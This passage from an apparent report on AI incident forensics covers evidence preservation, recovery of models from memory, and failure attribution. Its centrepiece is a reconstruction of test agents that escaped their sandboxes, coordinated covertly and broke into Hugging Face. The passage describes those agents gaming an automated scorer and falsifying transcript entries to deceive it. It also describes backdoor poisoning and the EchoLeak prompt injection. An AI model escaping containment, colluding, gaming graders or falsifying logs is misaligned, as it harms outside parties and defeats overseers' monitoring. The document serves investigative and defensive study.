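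OpenClaw does not save the context window it assembles, so Gruber and Hilgert had to approximate it from memory files, settings and transcripts. The transcript shows what a memory file contained when the agent read or edited it, but it does not show changes that a person made directly. The record of the model's reasoning is often incomplete too, because the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary of it, sometimes with an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but an investigator has no full text to compare them with.

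The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. It also leaves out main memory and network traffic, which might have contained some of the missing context. To test whether the five planes apply more widely, Gruber and Hilgert compared them with published lists of traces from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, and from the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-related trace fitted, but categories this broad would fit almost anything. The comparison was more useful for finding gaps, since it showed that the earlier AutoGen researchers had recovered no reasoning or structured records of actions, partly because they had not treated these as kinds of evidence to look for.

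Other software can leave much more evidence, or almost none. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* describes a test in which three programs that run models on a personal computer were given the same ten prompts on Windows and Linux. After a normal shutdown, LM Studio left every prompt and reply on the disk. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line, but no replies and no prompts from other programs. In interactive mode, llama.cpp left none of the prompts, so capturing the computer's memory during the session might have been the only way to recover them.

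### Recovering a model from memory

Sometimes investigators need the model itself, and the developer's stored copy is not good enough. Some models continue to learn after deployment, so the version in a particular car or phone may not exist anywhere else. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, showed how to recover such a model from a memory image, which is a copy of a machine's memory at one moment, and run it again in a laboratory. Their method works as follows:

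1. The investigator copies the computer's main memory, then the memory of its graphics chip.
2. The recovery software finds the running Python program in main memory. It searches the objects that Python is keeping track of until it finds the one that represents the model, which leads to the name and dimensions of each layer.
3. It matches each layer to its weights. On the graphics chip, the weights are just long runs of numbers without labels. The software uses addresses stored in main memory to find where each run begins, and the layer's dimensions to work out where it ends. It discards old data that no longer belongs to the model.
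4. It builds an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and copies in the weights.

The software recovered all 30 models in the main test, the largest with about 95 million weights. Each model scored exactly the same on test data before and after recovery. The models, which classified images or film reviews, covered only five designs, each run under six versions of two common software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Recovery took between about one minute and six hours.

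Oygenblik and colleagues simulated a self-driving car whose sign-recognition model kept learning from new images, to show what an investigator might do with a recovered model. An attacker had added images with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, which taught the model to read signs with that trigger as speed limits. A black-box test took about two days per model and found no backdoors. A white-box test on the recovered copies took about an hour and a half and identified the speed-limit class as compromised in every poisoned model, but it also raised four false alarms about other classes.

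This comparison covers only one method of each kind, so other black-box tests might do better. Finding a backdoor in the model would not prove that the backdoor caused a crash. The trigger worked less than 10% of the time in several of the poisoned models, and the investigator would still have to show that a sign at the scene carried the trigger.

While two models were learning, the team also took ten memory images of each, five minutes apart, and introduced poisoned training images partway through. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the trigger's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other, and stayed there after the poisoning stopped. A series of memory images could therefore help date an attack, whereas a single later image would show only that the model was compromised.

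AI Psychiatry recovers a model's layers and weights but not custom code written for the model, so many customised models would not run after recovery. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ZEN, that also recovers this code. ZEN compares the model with a library of public models, identifies the one it was built from, and applies the differences to a fresh copy. This worked for all 21 models tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights.

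However, the library contained the right base model in every case, which an investigator could not count on. The check on the Llama models was also fairly loose, because the team judged only whether their output on 100 text samples was reasonable, which would not detect a small change in behaviour.

Both tools need a complete memory image, which may be impossible to obtain if the hardware encrypts or isolates memory. In the AI Psychiatry tests, the graphics chip's memory was read through a debugging channel that opens when the program starts. Using the channel stops the program, which the operator of a live service might be reluctant to allow. A chatbot provider normally has the model's weights on file, so asking for the file would be much simpler. Memory recovery is likely to be more useful when a device has been seized, the model has changed since its release, or the owner refuses to cooperate.

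### Keeping the evidence intact

Investigators compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a copy as soon as they acquire it, and again during the analysis. Changing a single character would produce a different hash. The examiner in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* hashed the disk images and key files using SHA-256, a standard method. The examiner also kept a chain-of-custody log of when each item was transferred and what each person did with it.

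A matching hash shows only that the copy hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. If an employee edits a log on Monday and an investigator hashes it on Tuesday, later checks will match even though the log is false. To rule out such edits, the operator needs to have set up logs designed to reveal tampering beforehand.

Weights and datasets are easy to preserve in this way because they are fixed files. Retrieval stores, agent memory and settings keep changing, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend snapshots, which are copies of their state at a known time. In the financial example, the firm takes a snapshot of its retrieval store and exports its traces with hashes and timestamps. The provider does the same for the weights and fine-tuning data, and digitally signs the copies to show where they came from. The regulator can save only the transcripts and any version names the other parties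 report.

A snapshot preserves the store as it was when the firm copied it. If the firm discovers the bad advice three weeks late, the document that caused it may already be gone, unless the store keeps a history of changes. The firm should also copy the store, memory and settings at nearly the same time, because a store from Tuesday combined with settings from Friday could describe a system that never existed.

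Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. Switching off the financial agent would prevent further transactions but erase main memory, which with some software is the only place to find the prompts. If the agent keeps running, it could make more transactions and overwrite its own notes. A sensible compromise is usually to block its access to tools while the program keeps running, capture the memory, and then shut it down.

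Custody becomes harder to document when evidence passes between companies. The firm can hash the provider's files when they arrive, but it cannot check how the provider handled them before that. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that custody across organisations is among the least developed parts of the field. They also advise investigators to ask for the provider's evidence early, since later updates to the model may make the findings harder to reproduce.

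Even a perfect copy of the model may not reproduce the behaviour. The image classifiers in AI Psychiatry performed identically after recovery because their answers depended almost entirely on the weights and the image. An agent's behaviour also depends on chance and on the system around the model, which is why OpenClaw varied from run to run. Without version attestation, investigators may not know whether they have a copy of the right model.

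Investigators should preserve the model and as much of the surrounding system as they can. They should take particular care of the original logs and transcripts, because rerunning the system may show what it tends to do but cannot recreate a lost record of what it did during the incident.

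## How is the conduct of AI agents reconstructed after an incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an account of what the agents did, which makes this one of the best-documented incidents of its kind.

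Nobody had a complete record. The outside researchers could not use replay either, because OpenAI had already shut down the main model involved. They had to work out what happened from logs, messages and transcripts.

### The incident in outline

The evaluation used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to obtain a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

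The agents found a way to communicate by leaving messages in an internal store of software packages that they all used. They also reached the internet through this store and took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. From there they entered Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

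### Three partial records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. While stopping the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from the application on Modal. They tried to analyse these with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and produce a timeline in hours instead of days. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it still did not know which model had attacked it.

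Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The true total is probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only what it recovered. It had also decrypted most of the agents' commands and matched actions to the platform's own logs, which record how the servers responded to the commands in the agents' logs. More than two-fifths of the actions took place on July 11, according to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

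OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and the inquiry that led it to Hugging Face began on July 19 with a security alert about unusual activity around the package store. The alert had no visible connection to an incident at any other company. On July 20, OpenAI's responders searched files from an account that the agents had used to store material at another company, and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this exchange.

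The matching credentials were not conclusive by themselves, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had been exposed on the internet and another intruder could have found them. The shared account and the network name are much harder to explain as coincidence.

The third record came from two staff members of METR, the non-profit that compiled the incident catalogue discussed earlier, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, on terms agreed with the company. The three investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought, so they could study what the agents had read and how they had reasoned. Hugging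 Face could only infer this from the commands.

The three accounts are not fully independent, so where they agree, one may be based on another. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. The METR and Redwood team took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI used the team's findings in its analysis.

### Linking messages to the agents that wrote and read them

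The copy of the message board contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million began with a marker that the agents used for their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The team's software grouped fragments with similar names, put them in order and tried to decode the result. This reduced the 1.2 million entries to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand more probably left among the unsorted entries. The team examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher's help and found no sign of deliberate communication.

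The messages were often too terse to understand alone. To interpret one, the team looked in the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it, and for the places where other agents had read it. They did this on a large scale in four steps:

1. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through the transcripts one context window at a time. In each window it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on.
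2. It summarised what each message meant in context, and rated how far each message that an agent read had changed what that agent did next.
3. Software matched the written messages to the read ones, to link authors to readers.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by the project they belonged to.

The resulting database contained about 110,000 apparently different messages, well above the roughly 70,000 messages and files identified on the board. Wijk and colleagues think much of the excess consists of messages that agents tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. The database is therefore better for tracing influence between agents than for counting messages.

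This linking helped establish how the attack began. On July 9, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the other agents whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found working credentials on the internet and posted them. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return some of its own files. Another agent repeated this and posted instructions, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. Within hours, hundreds of agents had left other projects to join. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran the first commands on a Hugging Face server.

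The linked record shows a series of discoveries by different agents, each of which drew in other agents, though the commands alone could look like one attacker working through a plan. Some of the links are still guesses. The team thinks 38148c was looking for credentials at the request of a particular agent, because its chain of thought mentions a need to report to "MARB". They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not check it against the transcripts.

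### Rebuilding the times

To put the many agents' actions in order, the team needed to know when each action happened. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run, and OpenAI said it could not supply times for every action within the time and computing power available.

Sometimes, however, an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. The team used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 20 steps later at 10:10, the method places the fifth step at 10:02:30. This assumes that every step took equally long. If the first step was a program that ran for eight minutes, the estimate for the fifth would be about six minutes too early.

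To test the method, the team removed known times one by one and estimated each from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the true time. But agents tended to see the time in bursts, so most of the removed times had another known time close by. Where known times were sparse, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours.

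OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and the team's figures for these were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell in between, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. A sample of ten is too small to reveal an occasional large error, but OpenAI's published log of events allows a further comparison:

| Event | Time according to OpenAI | Time according to Wijk and colleagues |
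|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 UTC | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns internal files | July 11, 04:38 UTC | About 04:40 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 UTC | About 16:00 |

These times agree closely, though the METR and Redwood team may have taken some of them from OpenAI's earlier account. The two reports do not always match: OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials in the first discovery, while the team mentions two, and neither explains the difference.

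The two accounts also appear to disagree by seven hours about when the message board started. OpenAI's log puts the first message at 16:01 on July 8. The team puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00, and says the agent that wrote it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there and had made several as tests. The first message in OpenAI's log is probably one of those tests. The log recorded that an agent had created an entry, but the agent's reasoning was needed to show what the entry was for.

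### How much of the activity the records cover

At first, OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the team took random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. The team traced three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages, traced 25%, and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

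OpenAI then searched its records for every ExploitGym run between July 7 and July 13, by either of the two models involved, that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team repeated its test on the combined set with 100 random messages:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact action that had posted it.
- For six, they found the agent that was probably or clearly responsible, but not the action. In most of these cases part of the transcript was missing.
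- For one, they could not find the author.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. In a sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93, which is consistent with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. They identified the author in 99 cases, so the share of messages with a known author could be as low as about 95%, and "well over" is slightly too confident.

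The test also measures only activity on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could not have appeared in the sample. OpenAI's second search would not have found its transcript, although the first could have, because it looked for signs of the intrusion itself. Agents also communicated in other places, but OpenAI estimates that the copied board held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through the package store. The team's own searches of the transcripts suggest that channels outside the store, such as an external file-sharing service, carried only a small share of the traffic.

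The additional transcripts changed the account considerably. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team learned about some of the most important events only on its third and last visit, and understood several of them only on the final day. The team had previously taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a project stage, but it was part of the names of two agents. One had started the board, and the other had become one of its main coordinators. The team had the complete board by the end of its first visit, but could easily misread the messages without the transcripts.

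### What the agents did and what they wanted

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the investigation period, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

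The figure of 700 agents comes from a classifier that also counted preparations for the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials, so fewer than 700 may have got into Hugging Face's servers. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The report calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it, either directly or through other agents. The coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of a wider effort to cheat on the evaluation.

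Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The inference was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation, but the agents' chains of thought point to a different main motive.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive it, and hoped to find clues in records of other agents' runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched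 on any such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

To study motives, the team had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents found that 97 attackers were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. They classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60% of the attackers and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%.

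The split between 60% and 30% is weak evidence, because the team had no time to check the classifications carefully and an agent looking for records of earlier runs might have wanted a solution, information about the scorer or both. The broader finding that the scorer mattered a great deal has better support. The team believes that attempts to deceive the scorer accounted for most activity on the board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack, and many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

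### Missing and falsified entries

Most of the transcripts lack a small part of what the agent did. Sometimes the agent's computing environment crashed and reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of that period. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap, both sent by an agent that later noted in its chain of thought that it had found messages it did not remember sending. The team estimates that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. It initially calculated 7.5% but considers that too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. Other transcripts end too early, in one case more than three hours before the last message that the agent or one of its programs posted.

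Falsified entries are more troubling because a reader may not notice them. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show a tool call or result that differed from the real one. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The team found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators.

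The true number is probably higher. The classifier that found the 96 cases missed some others, including one by the agent that had started the board, and it was more likely to find clumsy falsifications than convincing ones. The team argues that if agents had progressed to serious falsification, there should be cases of intermediate quality, and it found none. An agent also had to take visible steps to prepare a false entry. These are good arguments, but they don't rule out a few successful falsifications.

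OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The METR and Redwood team, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, but neither report says they do. The team's finding is better supported because the team gives a minimum number of cases and describes several.

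The best way to check a doubtful entry is to compare it with a record that someone else kept. If a transcript shows that an agent downloaded a file from Hugging Face, the platform's logs may confirm it. Both of the team's main datasets came from OpenAI, so systematically comparing them with Hugging Face's logs would be valuable.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the package store and might have been able to edit or delete messages. The team found several attempts to do this before July 13 but no successful ones, but it did not have the transcripts from the following week. It thinks major changes to the record are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

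### Relying on AI to analyse AI

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the team's analysis, often directing other agents. The team estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript. Clio cost about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, but those conversations were far shorter and Clio only grouped them.

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The amount of text supports this. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, they would have contained about a billion words in total, and a person reading 250 words a minute full-time would have needed more than 30 years to read them.

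To look for a particular kind of behaviour, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every context window, list the relevant entries and rate each from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up the surrounding text and wrote a report with examples. The team ran 12 of these searches over the full dataset. Team members checked what they could, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages, and there was not enough time to read or use all the results.

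The team caught a number of errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the team did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to deceive the scorer directly, so the team combined the two categories. Results also depended heavily on how the team defined a behaviour. With a narrow definition, about 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, while broader definitions in earlier searches gave about 50%.

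The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem because the attacking agent had approval from the message board, but that approval came from other agents. If the analysts made similar judgements elsewhere, the report may understate how much deception there was.

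The analysts may also have deceived the team deliberately, which would be more serious. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the team worried that reading about agents helping each other might encourage it to do the same. They saw no instance of this, but they are not confident they would have recognised one. Having a model from another developer repeat some of the work would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face had used such a model, but only because the commercial ones were unavailable to it.

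Greenblatt concluded from the investigation that the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to explain them. One investigation cannot establish such a trend, and this one was difficult partly because the team at first received incomplete data. His concern is still reasonable. The agents in this case wrote their messages and reasoning in more or less ordinary language, and OpenAI had kept most of it, but later investigations may lack these advantages.

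Errors by AI analysts also matter more for some findings than for others. When an analyst reports that an agent posted a particular message, a researcher can check the transcript, so the links between messages and agents are fairly reliable. The number of attackers depends on hundreds of separate classifications, but a modest error rate would not change the overall conclusion. The findings about motives and deception are the least certain, because they depend on an AI's interpretation of passages that the researchers mostly did not have time to read in full.

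## Which step or component caused the failure?

A full record of an incident shows the order of events but does not identify the cause. In the Hugging Face case, the exposed credentials, the route to the internet through OpenAI's package store and the unsolvable tasks all contributed, and changing any one of them might have prevented the attack. An investigator who has to recommend a repair or assign responsibility needs a way to choose among these causes.

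### The possible causes

Most failures of a deployed system fall under one or more of seven headings. The examples here concern an agent that manages clients' investments.

| Possible cause | Example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The agent misreads a fee table that it received correctly | Compare what the model received with what it wrote |
| Ambiguous instruction | A client asks for "the safer fund" and two funds fit | Replay with a clearer request |
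| Injected instruction | An email tells the agent to recommend a product | Replay without that text |
| Corrupted retrieval | Someone has altered a document in the retrieval store | Compare the store with an earlier copy, then replay with the original document |
| Faulty tool | A price service returns yesterday's price | Check the result against the service's own records |
| Serving fault | A misconfigured server garbles the model's output | Send the same request to different servers |
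| Changed model | The provider updates the model overnight | Send the same requests to the old and new versions |

These categories of cause can overlap. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in the retrieval store both corrupts retrieval and injects an instruction. Model error is the easiest cause to blame by mistake, so investigators should check the model's input first. There are separate questions about whether the model knew that the action was unwanted and whether its training produced the tendency to act that way.

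Some tool faults are easy to find. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), researchers introduced faults at the points where agents call tools, models and helper agents, and a tool that returned an error left an error status in the log. But if a tool returns the wrong price in the right format, the log probably shows no error, so the investigator needs a second record of the price to compare it with.

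Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation accident investigation and treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors are features of the agent, such as its training data, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. These lead to "cognitive errors", in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out a good one badly. They use the term only to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

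To find out which factors applied, they recommend that investigators ask for:

- **Activity logs.** These should cover the prompts, outside material, reasoning, outputs and timestamps, with separate records for each part of the harness. A filter that wrongly let something through would otherwise be invisible.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact version, the settings, a log of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the system so that they can rerun the incident.
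- **Tool information.** This includes each tool's version and permissions, any errors, and its state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to extend this list to agents compromised by an attacker. It adds a log of every read from and write to the agent's memory, a record of which agent delegated work to which, and the messages between agents. The memory log matters because an attacker may plant an instruction there weeks before the agent acts on it.

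Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. They could identify a contributing factor of each type from public information: the harness did not filter the email or block the disclosure, an outsider could add text to the assistant's input, and the model followed the instructions in that text. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised that it came from someone else and complied anyway, because Microsoft had not published the necessary logs and model reasoning.

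### Defining the decisive error

Research on failure attribution usually takes a narrower question, which is where in a transcript a failed run went wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, set out the standard definition. Take a failed run with steps 1 to *T*. Keep everything before step *t*, replace the agent's action at *t* with a correct one, and let the system continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step *t* is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest such step:

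*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* turns failure into success }

The replacement has to be feasible, meaning the agent could have done it with what it knew at the time. Otherwise an investigator could insert the right answer at any step and call that step decisive. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires the original step to be an error. Without this condition, an investigator could blame a reasonable first step because a different one would have happened to avoid the failure.

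Deng and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12 one agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16 another agent compared the lists and left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table showed in tenth place. At step 19 the system gave the wrong answer, five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, since the table from step 12 was correct.

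The definition is less clear when one component is supposed to check another. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that fails to catch it two steps later. Under the standard definition, the agent's error caused the failure, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Both answers are defensible, but the first is more useful for improving the agent and the second for improving the checks.

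### How well automated methods find it

Who&When, introduced in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some built by hand and some assembled automatically. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers had language models read the whole transcript at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Based on Jin and colleagues' figures, random guessing would find the step about 13% of the time, so these early methods were hardly better than chance at finding it.

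Methods have improved considerably since then. In DeFA, a language model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the step whose correction would probably have saved the run. In ReCast, a language model reads the transcript. A smaller network, trained on labelled failures, then uses that model's internal activity to rank the steps. This does not require access to the internals of the model that failed.

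The newer benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its makers produced deliberately. For each one, they replayed a successful run exactly up to some point and then introduced an error, so they knew where the failure began.

| Method and benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| ReCast, Who&When | not reported | 41.6% |
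| DeFA, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| ReCast, text runs from Who&When Pro | not reported | 91.4% |

The 91.4% figure is the least likely to hold in a real incident, because Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the benchmark they tested it on. When they trained it on separate data and tested it on Who&When, it found the step that caused the failure in 45.4% of the automatically assembled cases and 33.3% of the handmade ones, which tend to be longer. Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

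Better models alone do not explain the progress. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with model size. When Deng and colleagues gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the whole transcript and asked for the error, it found the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When cases, compared with 52.7% when it followed the DeFA procedure. But the simple approach came within three steps of the labelled error 68.5% of the time, against 71.7% for DeFA. An investigator who only needs to know which part of a transcript to read may therefore gain little from DeFA.

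Missing evidence is one reason for the remaining errors. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built their own benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, on which their main method found the right step in about 30% of cases. This fell to 17% when they removed the inputs and the system description, while accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Letting the method rerun the system raised step accuracy to 33%, so better records helped much more than replay for this task.

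The labels are a deeper problem. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. They often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, for example whether to search the web first or write code. A method that disagrees with a single official answer may therefore still be reasonable.

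In and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models are good at attribution and that earlier benchmarks were unfair to them. On the handmade systems, the best single model scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 means ranking the steps as the experts did and random guessing scores 0.13. Their experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, which makes full agreement less likely than if each had chosen one.

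One way to avoid relying on disputed labels is to test whether the proposed correction works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, took 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer. A model read each failed run and proposed replacing one action. They restored the simulation to the moment before that action, substituted the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a control, they restarted the agent from the same point with its original action, because it might have succeeded on a second try. With the best of 13 models, the success rate was 51.3 percentage points higher than in the control, but five of the failures were not fixed by any of the 13.

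This measures whether a correction works, which is not quite the same as finding the original cause, because a good later action can sometimes rescue a run. Canale and Soulis also used a simulation they could restore exactly, and kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts. Production incidents may happen only once, and the outside services involved may have changed since.

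### Replay when outputs vary

The standard definition treats a correction as either succeeding or failing, but agents' behaviour varies between runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore runs each version many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the original conditions and report how often the agent takes the same action. If it rarely does, the replay may be missing something important.

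Suppose an AI office assistant has sent a client list to an outside address shortly after reading a supplier's document. The investigator replays the task 50 times with the document in the context window and 50 times with a harmless document of similar length. The tools are simulated, so no data leaves the company. The assistant sends the list in 18 of the 50 runs with the suspect document and in 2 of the 50 without it.

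The difference is 32 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64/50 + 0.04 × 0.96/50), or about 7.3 points. The 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus two standard errors, from 18 to 46 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

A few replays could easily have missed the effect. Even with the suspect document, the assistant behaves properly 64% of the time, so it would behave properly in all three of three replays about one time in four (0.64³ ≈ 0.26). A single pair of runs would show misbehaviour with the document and proper behaviour without it only about 35% of the time.

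The result shows that the document makes the disclosure much more likely with this model and these settings. It does not prove that the document caused the original disclosure, because the assistant sometimes sends the list without the document. If the replays resemble the original conditions and the document never prevents a disclosure, about 16 of the 18 harmful runs happened because of the document. The odds would then be about eight to one that it caused the original disclosure.

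The test also does not show how the document had its effect. The document might contain a hidden instruction, or a harmless sentence that the assistant misread. The investigator could remove one paragraph at a time to find out. As with drift tests, many comparisons will produce some false alarms, so the investigator should confirm the result with fresh runs.

Replay can also help find the step where a run went wrong, but Shah points out that rerunning from step 3 makes the agent decide steps 4, 5 and 6 again as well. If the real mistake was at step 5, the outcome will often improve, so step 3 will also appear to be a cause. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step where a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference, since after that the agent is committed. In his example, an injected message tricks an agent into paying a refund, and the rule selects the step where the agent decides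 to pay, not the later step where it calls the payment tool. This rule may select a later step than the standard definition, which is the earliest decisive error, so a report should state which rule the investigator used.

### When causes interact

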